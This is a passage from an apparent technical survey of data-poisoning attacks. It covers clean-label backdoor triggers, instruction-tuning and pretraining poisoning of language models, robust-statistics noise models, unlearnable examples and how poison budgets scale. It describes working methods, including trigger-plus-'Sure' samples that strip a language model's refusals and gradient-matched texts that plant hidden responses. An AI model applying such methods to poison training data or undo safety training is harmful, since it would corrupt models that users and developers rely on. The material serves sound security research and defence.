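A formula from Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, makes this precise for a simple text classifier that adds up a weight for each word. If a sample has the label "positive", it pushes up the trigger's weight by an amount proportional to

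x_T(1 − p),

where x_T is the number of times the trigger appears and p is the probability of "positive" that the model already predicts. Suppose the trigger appears once. In a glowing review with p = 0.95, the push is 0.05. In a scathing review that the attacker has mislabelled as positive, with p = 0.05, it is 0.95, or 19 times as strong. An attacker who can't change labels can still look for lukewarm reviews that count as positive but that the model finds doubtful. At p = 0.5 the push is ten times that of the glowing review.

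Turner and colleagues applied the same principle to images by making the birds harder to recognise. One method used a generative network to blend each bird slightly towards another class. A more effective method searched for the small change to the pixels that most increased a separately trained classifier's error on the correct label. The attacker then added the pattern. People could still recognise the birds, but the model had to rely on the pattern to classify them. With 75 poisoned images per target class, the attack now exceeded 50% success for half of the classes. With 300 images, it worked even when the pattern in the training images was faint, as long as the attacker used a fully visible version later.

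Making the images more difficult doesn't always strengthen the backdoor. A little random noise strengthened it, but a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that when an image has almost no recognisable content, the model needs to learn only a weak link between pattern and class, which is then too weak to override the content of a clear picture of something else.

Attackers can also design a better trigger. In *Narcissus* (2022), the attacker trains a substitute model f, then searches for a faint pattern δ that minimises the loss Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over images x of the target class, where y is that class's label. This pattern acts as strong evidence for the class, so the victim's model readily learns to rely on it. The attacker needs examples of the target class and some unrelated public images, but none of the victim's other data.

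The same experiments tested two older triggers, BadNets (a small patch) and Blend (a faint overlay), with and without control over labels:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | BadNets, correct labels | BadNets, wrong labels | Blend, correct labels | Blend, wrong labels | Narcissus, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 (0.05%) | 2.6% | 88.1% | 1.4% | 78.0% | 97.4% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 (0.024%) | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 30.2% | 99.9% |
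| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 (0.05%) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 85.8% |

Control over labels made two otherwise useless attacks strong on CIFAR-10, but it did not help on Tiny-ImageNet, where the older triggers failed with both correct and wrong labels. Narcissus used only correct labels and still did better than any of the older attacks, so a well-designed trigger can more than make up for a lack of control over labels. The comparison did not test Narcissus with wrong labels, so how much they would add is unknown.

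The choice of images to poison matters too. In *Wicked Oddities* (2024), attacks that put Narcissus triggers on 25 CIFAR-10 images succeeded 13.1% of the time when the images were easy to classify, 56.2% when they were random and 89.7% when they were hard. The figure for random images is far below the 97.4% in the original Narcissus experiments with the same number of images, which suggests that success at such small budgets depends heavily on details of the set-up.

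Despite Narcissus, *HalluProbe* (2026) still describes clean-label backdoors as generally weaker than those with wrong labels, though harder to notice. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) point out in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* that a reviewer who finds an obviously hateful tweet labeled "no hate speech" will suspect tampering. A harmless tweet with the same label and an added trigger gives the reviewer much less reason for suspicion.

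### When every word is both content and label

This division between content and labels breaks down for models that learn to predict the next word. In pretraining, the loss for a text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is

−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

Each word xᵢ is the label at its own position and part of the content at every later one. In "The capital of France is Paris", the word "France" is the label for "The capital of" and then helps the model predict "Paris". The idea of a wrong label has no clear meaning here, because the label is by definition whatever word the writer put next. The threat model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) therefore lets the attacker change a fixed number of samples in any way, with no separate limit on labels.

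Fine-tuning data has two visible parts, an instruction and a response, and researchers have applied the older term "clean-label" to it, sometimes with a looser meaning. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) treats the response as the label and counts it as clean if it is meaningful and grammatical. A fluent answer that quietly advertises a product would pass, although an honest annotator would not have written it. Wan and colleagues, who work with tasks that have right answers, still require the output to be correct. Two attacks can therefore both be "clean-label" but assume very different attacker capabilities.

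Limits on the size of the change don't carry over well from images to text either. An attacker can slightly alter every pixel of a photograph without changing what it shows, but replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attackers who target text often resort to methods such as swapping in synonyms. It also proposes measuring how far labels depart from those a person would assign, instead of sorting attacks into clean-label and dirty-label. Wording can matter as much as quantity, since in *Agentic Backdoors*, a study of AI agents, success varied greatly with the phrasing of the poison at the same budget.

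For language models, a more useful question is who writes each part of a sample. The chatbot user in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments writes the prompt and the rating but not the answer. An outside contractor might write answers to prompts the developer chose. Someone who publishes a web page writes the whole sample.

Even an attacker who can write the whole sample may not need to include a harmful answer. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) used poisoned samples that paired unsafe requests containing a trigger with the one-word answer "Sure". None of the training data contained a harmful answer. Once a fine-tuning set of 1,000 to 10,000 samples included more than about 50 poisoned ones, models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters gave harmful answers to as many as 80% of unsafe requests with the trigger. The models could presumably write such answers already, and the poisoned samples trained them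 to stop refusing when the trigger was present. A filter that searches fine-tuning data for harmful answers would not catch these samples.

### Teaching a model something its training data never contains

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) went further, adapting gradient matching to pretraining to teach language models a response that appeared nowhere in the training data. The method was meant as a defence, to let the owner of a dataset find out whether someone has trained a model on it. The owner plants a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). A model that later gives the planned response to the prompt has almost certainly learned from the dataset. An attacker could plant harmful behaviour in the same way.

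The obvious method is to put the secret prompt and response directly into the training data. This works best, but a developer can stop the model from repeating passages it has memorised. Bouaziz and colleagues instead looked for texts whose gradients point in the same direction as that of the secret pair. Training on these texts moves the model towards the secret response without including that response in the data.

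The search is harder for text because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. The method therefore starts with a probability for every possible token at each position, gradually adjusts those probabilities to improve the match, and then samples tokens from them.

The experiments used models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. For the largest model, with four secret responses of five tokens each, the probability of matching the secrets so well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The poisoning did not noticeably change scores on standard tests of ability.

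That probability is strong evidence that the model learned from the poisoned data, but it is not an attack success rate. The test counts a secret token as found if it is among the model's most likely next tokens, for instance the top 20, even if the model would normally write something else. This is enough for a dataset owner, but an attacker usually needs the model to produce the response.

Larger models were more sensitive to the poison, and poison prepared on a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. But the attacker had to know how the victim's model splits text into tokens, and had to pretrain a similar model first. The poisoned texts were gibberish, and an off-the-shelf classifier rated all of them low quality, so ordinary data cleaning could have removed them. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the texts, and they expect that further work could make them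 harder to spot.

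## Does it matter whether the attacker adds samples or changes existing ones?

An attacker who can write every word of a sample still has to get it into the training set. Inserting it leaves all the clean samples in place to counteract it. Modifying a clean sample also removes the original, so it amounts to a deletion plus an insertion. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) treats modification as equivalent to that combination.

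The median, the middle value of a sorted list, shows how much the deletion helps the attacker. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the median of the numbers 1 to 100 and can either add ten numbers or change ten existing ones.

| What the attacker does | Size of the list | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 50.5 |
| Inserts ten very large numbers | 110 | 55.5 |
| Deletes the ten smallest numbers | 90 | 55.5 |
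| Replaces the ten smallest with very large numbers | 100 | 60.5 |

The insertions and the deletions each move the median by 5, and the replacements move it by 10. An attacker who could only insert numbers would need twenty of them to move the median to 60.5. For this reason, some guarantees against poisoning count a modification as two changes.

The attacker also has to delete the right numbers. Replacing the ten largest with even larger ones leaves the median at 50.5. If the ten are picked at random, the median rises to about 56 on average, hardly more than with insertion alone. For some statistics, such as the average, deletion adds nothing, because a single inserted number can already move the average as far as the attacker likes.

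The same thing happens in a model such as the spam filter. Inserting 100 spam emails raised the score of a competitor's name to 0.66, but even 1,000 would raise it only to 0.94, because the 50 legitimate emails that contain the name remain. An attacker who could overwrite those 50 with spam containing the name would raise the score to 1. But if no clean email contains a word, inserting one spam email with that word is enough for a score of 1, and the attacker gains nothing by deleting emails. Most backdoor attackers are in this position because their triggers are rare.

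### Contamination in robust statistics

Statisticians have studied since the 1960s how far bad data can throw off an estimate. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, set out the main models. In Huber's contamination model, named after the statistician Peter Huber, the data come from the mixture

(1 − ε)X + εN,

where X is the true distribution and N is any distribution the attacker chooses. This attacker only inserts, and chooses N without seeing the clean samples. In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects all n samples, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary ones in their place.

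*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) also sets a budget for deletion, under which the attacker may remove εn of the n clean samples. The samples that remain are all genuine, so the poison share is zero whatever the value of ε, and a defender who searches the training set for bad samples will find none.

The strong attacker can see the data and delete samples, while Huber's attacker can do neither. Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that a defender can cancel the advantage of seeing the data by collecting a much larger dataset and running the original algorithm on a random part of it. An attacker who doesn't know which samples the algorithm will use gains little by tailoring the poison to them. The larger dataset may have to be very large, since their bound grows with the fourth power of the original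 size. Still, they conclude that keeping a dataset private does not make it much more robust than publishing it.

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied deletion in one of the simplest statistical decisions, choosing which of two known distributions produced the data. They measured an attack by how many samples the statistician needs to decide reliably. Up to a constant factor, an attacker who both adds and deletes at rate ε does no more harm than one who only adds at rate 2ε. The 2 can't be lowered in general. Deletion alone is about as strong as insertion alone. The median shows the same pattern.

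However, doubling ε can greatly increase the number of samples needed. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that, for some pairs of distributions, even a tiny increase in ε has this effect. A test tuned to an ε slightly below the true one can be no better than guessing.

The factor of two also does not hold when a few samples carry most of the information. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a family of distributions in which only one value occurs more than once, and that value is the mean. With clean data, a statistician can find the mean by waiting for the first repeated value. An attacker who can delete the samples with that value erases all information about the mean.

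*Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (Ben-David, Bie and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar construction to prove a general result about estimating an unknown distribution from a known family. If clean data are enough to do this, the task remains possible when an attacker inserts samples, with an extra error proportional to the share inserted. The learner can try every sufficiently large subset of the data, at least one of which contains no poison, and pick the best of the resulting estimates, though this would take far too long in practice. But for some families, the task becomes impossible once an attacker can delete samples. Each distribution in such a family has one point that identifies it, and the attacker removes that point from the data.

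### Malicious and nasty noise

Learning theorists similarly ask how much error a model must make if an attacker controls part of its labelled training data. Their oldest model of such an attacker is malicious noise, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. The attacker gains control of each sample independently with probability η, and can then replace it with any content and any label. The noise rate η is therefore the expected poison share.

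Malicious noise resembles modification because it replaces clean samples, but those samples are chosen at random, not by the attacker. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) therefore describes this attacker as able to add corrupted samples but not to remove good ones.

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below e only if

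η < e/(1 + e).

The bound holds for any algorithm, no matter how much data or computing time it has. A simplified version of the argument uses two rules that agree about all emails except one, which makes up a share e of clean mail. One rule classifies that email as spam and the other as legitimate, so a learner who picks the wrong rule has an error of e. The attacker uses every poisoned sample to submit the disputed email with the wrong label. It then appears with the correct label in a share (1 − η)e of the training data and with the wrong label in a share η. The two are equal when

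(1 − η)e = η, which gives η = e/(1 + e).

At that point the learner can only guess, and more data won't help because the proportions stay the same. For an error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%. Out of 1,000 training samples, 909 are clean, and about 91 of those are the disputed email with its correct label. The other 91 samples are poisoned and contain the same email with the wrong label, so each label appears equally often.

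Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, studied a more powerful "nasty" attacker, who sees the whole training set before picking which samples to replace, again a share η on average. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η, so guaranteeing an error of 10% now requires a noise rate of at most 5%.

In the same example, the disputed email appears 100 times in 1,000 clean samples. The nasty attacker changes the label on 50 of these, leaving 50 correct and 50 wrong. Each change removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, so it narrows the gap between correct and wrong labels by two. The nasty attacker needs 50 samples, compared with 91 for the malicious one.

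Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that the limit is also 2η for attackers who can flip labels but not alter the samples' content, as long as they choose which labels to flip. So in the worst case, choosing which samples to corrupt matters more than controlling what they contain.

Both bounds assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A model that called the disputed email spam half the time would be wrong about it only half the time, whichever rule was true. Blanc worked out the lowest error that such randomised models can guarantee. With a noise rate of 10%, the limits are:

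| Model's answers | Malicious noise | Nasty noise |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | 2η = 20% |
| Randomised | ½ · η/(1 − η) = 5.6% | 1.5η = 15% |

Randomising helps much more against malicious noise than against nasty noise, so the nasty attacker's advantage grows from a factor of just under two to almost three. If the learner knows how clean inputs are distributed, the limit for nasty noise falls to η, or 10%, presumably because deletions are then easier to notice. A trustworthy set of unlabelled samples is enough to achieve this lower limit.

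### When the two kinds of noise are equivalent

These limits do not account for computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* whether a task that a fast algorithm can learn under malicious noise can also be learned by a fast algorithm under nasty noise.

The answer is yes if the algorithm has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. If it reaches an error of e under malicious noise, there is also a fast algorithm that reaches roughly

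e(1 − η) + η

under nasty noise at the same rate. Deleting clean samples makes the rest look as if they came from a different distribution, and the algorithm can by definition handle any distribution. With η at 10% and e at its malicious limit of 11.1%, the formula gives 20%, which is exactly the nasty limit of 2η.

If the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution, the gap can be arbitrarily large. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, under this assumption there is a task that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy at some malicious noise rate, but for which no fast algorithm can get 51% of answers right at a nasty noise rate 1,000 times lower.

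The task hides a secret key in the labels of some of the inputs, and without the key nobody can predict the other labels. A malicious attacker can add copies of an input with the opposite label. The conflicting labels show that this part of the key is unreliable, and the learner reconstructs it from the rest with an error-correcting code. A nasty attacker can replace the original label, which leaves no conflict. The encoded keys consist almost entirely of zeros, so the attacker can erase the key on a small budget by changing its few ones to zeros.

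Blanc and colleagues built this task for the proof and call it artificial. They also found a large group of algorithms for which the gap is at most a factor of about two. These algorithms ignore contradictions, so adding the same input once with each label does not affect their output. If one of them tolerates malicious noise at rate η, some fast algorithm tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. Against these algorithms, a malicious attacker needs two samples to match one replacement by a nasty attacker, one to cancel the original and one to add the new content. A factor of two is therefore a sensible default, but it could badly underestimate an attacker who can delete the few samples that a task depends on.

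### Unlearnable examples

Unlearnable examples are images that their owners have altered slightly so that models can't learn anything useful from them. The poisoner may be an artist who doesn't want companies to train on their pictures. This is an indiscriminate, clean-label attack by modification, and it requires the attacker to modify almost the whole training set.

In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) add to each image a faint pattern that even a very simple model can match to the image's label. A network trained on these images learns the patterns and largely ignores the objects. When they modified all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.1% to 12.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. They then added the patterns to new images, and the network predicted the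 pattern's label 96% of the time.

The effect almost disappears if some of the images stay clean:

| Share of images modified | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, clean images only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| 90% | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| 100% | 12.8% | – |

Accuracy drops sharply only when more than 80% of the images are modified, and at that point a network trained on just the remaining clean images does badly too. The damage therefore comes almost entirely from losing clean images rather than from training on the modified ones, so an attacker who could only add such images would achieve very little.

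Liu and colleagues explain this through the gradients that each group of images contributes to training. They found that the average gradient of the modified images is nearly at right angles to that of the clean ones. If it is exactly at right angles, one training step with step size λ changes the loss on the clean images by

−λ(1 − ε)‖∇L‖²,

where ε is the share of modified images and ∇L is the gradient of the clean loss. The change is negative for any ε below 1, so the model keeps improving. At ε = 0.9 it improves a tenth as fast per step as on clean data, but the poison never pushes it backwards. Gradient matching, the targeted attack on CIFAR-10, needs only 1% of the images because it aims their gradients at the attacker's goal.

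Liu and colleagues call this limit a fundamental property of unlearnable examples, but other results suggest that it depends on the method. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), training on a half-modified set gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for the clean half alone, so adding the modified images made the model worse. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) had already reported that adding poisoned images often had this effect. The method in *When Priors Backfire* (2026) also lowered accuracy when 10% to 30% of the images were modified, but only slightly. Even 69.7% is far above the near-chance accuracy that modifying every image produces.

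An attacker who only wants to reduce accuracy on one class needs to poison far less of the data. Liu and colleagues found that modifying a single class mainly damages accuracy on that class. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tested this on the bird class in CIFAR-10, among others. The model mistook images from the modified classes for other classes but rarely mistook other images for the modified classes. Birds make up only 10% of the dataset, so an attack can modify every image in a class and still have a low overall poison share.

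Few people could modify a whole dataset. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) gives the example of a social media company that alters everything its users post. If only some users protect their pictures, only those users benefit. Even modifying every training image isn't always enough. In one such test by Liu and colleagues, adversarial training, a slow method that trains a model on deliberately distorted images, brought accuracy back up to 83%.

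### Who can insert and who can modify

Most outsiders can only add samples. People who publish web pages or send emails add to the data developers may collect, but they can't change what others have written. A website's owner can also remove samples by taking pages down before anyone copies them.

Modification requires access to something that is already in the dataset or that developers are about to collect. Editing an existing wiki article before a developer copies it is modification, whereas writing a new article is insertion. An attacker can also modify samples in image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, because each developer downloads the pictures separately. If the domain registration for a listed address lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and put up a different picture, which developers will then download with the old caption. This attacker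 controls the content of the sample but not its label.

These two attackers differ in how freely they can choose which samples to replace. A wiki editor can target the articles that contradict the claim they want a model to learn, which makes them similar to a nasty attacker, at least until other editors undo the changes. Someone buying lapsed addresses is limited to those available, so chance largely decides which samples they can replace, as in malicious noise, and being able to delete samples helps them much less. In a very large training set, removing a few hundred clean pages makes little difference unless those pages hold most of what the set contains on a subject.

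## How is the poison budget counted, and why has it usually been a fraction?

Most researchers state the poison budget as a fraction of the training set, partly for convenience. A count would be more natural for attackers who edit wiki articles or buy lapsed domains, because they can corrupt a certain number of samples. On a fixed benchmark the two are interchangeable. CIFAR-10 always has 50,000 training images, so 1% is always 500. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) still uses a fraction, ρ, and lets its attacker replace ρn of the n training samples, rounded down.

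Stating the budget as a share of the dataset also seems to allow comparisons between datasets of different sizes, but only if the same share has roughly the same effect on each.

### The same share on larger and smaller datasets

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested four attacks with the poison share fixed at 1%. The training set grew from 500 CIFAR-10 images to all 50,000, so the number of poisoned images rose from 5 to 500.

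The attacks include feature collision and the clean-label backdoor by Turner and colleagues. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target image with several poisoned images, so that the network's representation of the target is a weighted average of theirs. The hidden trigger backdoor uses poisoned images that show no trigger, but the network represents them like images that have one.

| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 400 of 40,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
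|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 76% | 80% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 76% | 43% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 4% | 68% | 92% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 56% | 62% | 53% |

Most of these figures have a standard error of 4 to 7 percentage points, so the large changes are real. With a poison budget of 1% of a 500-image training set, the convex polytope attack looks perfect and the clean-label backdoor looks useless. With 1% of 50,000 images, the backdoor is by far the stronger attack. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that a percentage alone does not allow a fair comparison between attacks.

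A count alone would not have done so either. In a second set of experiments, all four attacks faced the same victim, a network that had learned from a different dataset and then had only its last layer retrained on CIFAR-10 images. Here Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the budget in two ways, once with the training set fixed at 2,500 images and once with the share fixed at 1%. Putting the results for feature collision side by side shows what dilution does:

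| Poisoned images | Success in a set of 2,500 | Success at a 1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% (set of 5,000) |
| 100 | 59% | 23% (set of 10,000) |
| 250 | 93% | 14% (set of 25,000) |

With 250 poisoned images, the success rate was 93% in the small training set and 14% in one ten times as large. At a constant 1% share, the success rate stayed between 10% and 23% as the number of poisoned images rose from 10 to 500. The share therefore predicted success better than the count for this attack and this victim. For the convex polytope attack, neither the share nor the count was enough to predict success, because at a 1% share the success rate fell from 33% with 25 poisoned images to 4% with 500. The two backdoors never exceeded a 10% success rate in these experiments, so we can learn little about the budget from them.

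Anyone who reports a share should therefore also report the size of the training set, from which readers can work out the count.

### Why the average loss depends on the share

There is also a theoretical reason for using a share. Minimising the total loss over all samples gives the same model as minimising the average loss, and with a poison share ε the average is

(1 − ε)L_clean + εL_poison,

where L_clean and L_poison are the average losses on the clean and the poisoned samples. The size of the training set does not appear. If the clean and the poisoned data both grow tenfold, the formula stays the same and so does the best model. If only the clean data grow, ε falls and the best model moves back towards the one that clean data alone would produce.

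Developers often add a penalty for large parameters (regularisation), which can make the effect of a given poisoned share depend on the size of the training set. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) points out that if the loss is a sum over samples and the penalty has a fixed weight λ, the penalty's weight relative to the average loss is λ divided by the total number of samples, so it is a tenth as strong in a set ten times as large. Two experiments with the same poisoned share and the same λ can therefore produce different models if their training sets differ in size.

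### How much poison it takes to hold a model in place

Suppose an indiscriminate attacker wants training to end at some particular set of bad parameters. Training settles only where the gradient of the average loss is zero, since otherwise the next step moves the parameters somewhere else. At the bad parameters the clean samples have an average gradient g_clean, which pulls the model away. The poisoned samples must cancel it:

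(1 − ε)g_clean + εg_poison = 0.

If no poisoned sample can have a gradient longer than G, then ε|g_poison| is at most εG. It must equal (1 − ε)|g_clean|, which gives

ε ≥ |g_clean| / (|g_clean| + G).

With |g_clean| = 1 and G = 9, the attacker needs a share of at least 10%. An attacker who inserts samples therefore needs about 111,000 of them for a million clean samples and about 111 million for a billion. Each poisoned sample can offset at most nine clean ones, so the number of poisoned samples has to grow in proportion to the clean data. The formula has the same form as the limit for malicious noise, e/(1 + e), where poisoned samples also had to balance clean ones.

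*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) works out this kind of threshold for common models. The threshold is the number of poisoned samples per clean sample, so a value of 1 means poisoned samples make up 50% of the training set.

Their result for logistic regression, a simple two-class model, is sharper than the bound above because it looks only at the part of the gradient that lies along the target parameters w. A sample contributes

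−t / (1 + eᵗ)

to that part, where t is the score that the target model gives to the sample's label. This value never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. Making a sample more extreme does not help the attacker beyond that point, because the target model already fits the sample so well that its gradient shrinks. If the clean data contribute ⟨w, g_clean⟩ on average, the attacker needs at least

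τ = ⟨w, g_clean⟩ / 0.28

poisoned samples per clean one. For a clean contribution of 0.028, τ is 0.1, so the attacker has to add 100,000 samples to a million clean ones, a share of 9.1%.

If the clean contribution is negative, any poisoned share is enough. But it can be negative only if scaling up the model's parameters would reduce its loss on clean data, which is impossible for a model that gets every clean sample wrong.

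Lu and colleagues checked the threshold on an artificial dataset of 200 points, using target models that misclassified everything. Their attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% when the amount of poison reached the threshold, but not below it.

### When a single sample is enough

The threshold exists only if there is a limit on how large a gradient one sample can contribute. In least-squares regression, which fits a line to numbers, a sample's gradient is (w·x − y)x, which grows without limit as the attacker makes x or y more extreme. Lu and colleagues show that an attacker can therefore reach any target model with any share of poisoned data above zero. A single sufficiently extreme value among a billion ordinary ones can do this, at least if nobody checks the data.

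A threat model that allows arbitrary content therefore cannot treat the share as a measure of the attacker's power. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, make the same point about developers who train on everything they receive. They study developers who first delete outliers, which limits the damage that each remaining sample can do. If the attacker adds εn samples to n clean ones, the loss of the resulting model is approximately at most

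(average clean loss of θ) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any sample that passes the filter),

for whichever model θ makes this total smallest. Once the filter is fixed, the attacker's budget enters only through ε. Here ε is relative to the clean data, so 3% means 2.9% of the final training set and 30% means 23%.

The damage that a given share of poisoned data can do depends strongly on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues found that adding 3% poisoned data raised the test error of a film review classifier from 12% to 23%. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, the error was no more than 4% even with 30% poisoned data. The digits form two well-separated groups, so almost any harmful sample looks like an outlier. The reviews have thousands of irrelevant word features that an attacker can use to hide an attack.

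Both results assume a filter that knows the true centre of each class. When the filter had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them, and a 30% poison budget raised the error on the digits to 40%. Adding poisoned samples therefore strengthened the attack both by giving them more weight in training and by loosening the limit on what each one could contain.

### Damage below the threshold

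The gradient threshold is the amount needed to reach one particular model, and an attacker may be content with less. Lu and colleagues turned their theory into an attack called gradient cancelling:

1. Take a model trained on clean data and change its parameters directly until it performs badly. This is the target model.
2. Compute the gradient of the clean data at those parameters.
3. Copy some training images and adjust their pixels, keeping their labels, until their gradients cancel the clean one as nearly as possible.
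4. Train a new model from scratch on the clean and the poisoned images together.

Gradient matching, which changes the prediction for a single image, only has to align the direction of the gradients. Gradient cancelling also has to match their size, which is why the ratio of poisoned to clean samples matters so much.

The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at three poison shares. The last two columns show the target model's accuracy loss and the estimated poison share needed to reach it.

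| Dataset and model | 2.9% | 9.1% | 50% | Target model | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, logistic regression | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 53% |
| Handwritten digits, small image network | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, larger image network | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 56% |
| TinyImageNet, larger image network | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 | 52% |

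Reaching the target takes about as much poison as clean data, but this threshold is not the smallest dangerous budget, since a 2.9% share of poison already did more than half of the damage on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. For models with more than two classes, the threshold is also only an estimate. Lu and colleagues could prove a minimum of only about a quarter as many poisoned samples, or an eleventh on TinyImageNet, and for neural networks even an attacker who exceeds it may fail.

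The attacker in these experiments was also strong, knowing the victim's training data and type of network and able to give pixels values that no real image has. When Lu and colleagues restricted pixels to the normal range, the accuracy loss for logistic regression fell from about 23 points to 11 at a 2.9% poison share, and from 67 points to 29 at a 50% share. Restricting the pixels lowers G in the formula, so each poisoned sample cancels less of the clean gradient and the attacker needs more of them.

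Earlier attacks were much weaker at the same budget. The stronger of the two that Lu and colleagues tested lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only 6.0 points at a 2.9% share. A published figure for the damage at some share may therefore reflect the attack more than the model. It can also depend on how much accuracy there is to lose. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, the attack lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points on one dataset, where the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time.

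### General damage to language models

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how the poison share affects a language model's general quality. They pretrained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text and inserted sequences in which a chatbot responds with random characters or switches to French. For every poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same size, number of tokens and settings.

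They compared the two by their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, and a lower value is better. The damage is

Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1,

so a Δ of 0.05 means that poisoning raised perplexity by 5%. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

in which a was not a whole number.

This was unexpected, because a smooth model should give a = 2. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, the clean loss is θ²/2 and the poison loss is (θ − 1)²/2. Training on clean data alone gives θ = 0, and replacing a share ε of the data with poison moves it to θ = ε. The clean loss is then ε²/2, so halving the poison share cuts the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of parameters if the losses are smooth enough and the clean model is at a proper minimum.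 The parameters move in proportion to ε, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that movement.

The proposed explanation is heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but not negligible. In a simplified regression model, the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means heavier tails. The learner cuts off all values above a limit T. Raising T keeps more of the information in rare clean samples but gives poisoned samples more influence, and the best T depends on ε.

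The outcome also depends on how much clean data there is for each feature:

- **Little clean data per feature.** One poisoned sample can overwhelm the few clean samples for its feature and cause an error of order T². The share determines how many features this happens to. The total damage is of order T^(−q) + εT², and choosing the best T gives a = q/(q + 2).
- **Plenty of clean data per feature.** Every feature receives some poison, but clean samples dilute it, so its effect is only of order εT. The total damage is of order (T^(1−q) + εT)², and the best T gives a = 2 − 2/q.

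For q = 2, the exponent is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. For q = 4, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5. Simulations of the regression model matched both formulas.

The link to real language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training after a limited time acts like the cut-off T, because the model has not yet learned the directions in which the loss changes very slowly. Their argument depends on assumptions that they present as hypotheses. C and a also changed during training, and both increased with model size when each model had trained for its planned length. No single exponent would therefore apply to a commercial model, and the power law may not hold for the very small shares that a real attacker is likely to achieve.

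### What happens to a fixed number of samples

Even so, the power law gives a way to estimate what dilution does to an indiscriminate attack. If the attacker's count m stays fixed and is small compared with the clean count n, then ε is roughly m/n and the damage is

Δ ≈ C(m/n)ᵃ.

As the clean data grow, this tends to zero for any positive a, as long as C and a stay the same. The exponent determines how fast:

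| Growth in clean data | Damage left if a = 2 | Damage left if a = 1 | Damage left if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 100 times | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

Developers usually enlarge the model along with the data, and because C rises with model size, this would offset some of the decline. C would have to grow as fast as nᵃ to cancel the decline completely.

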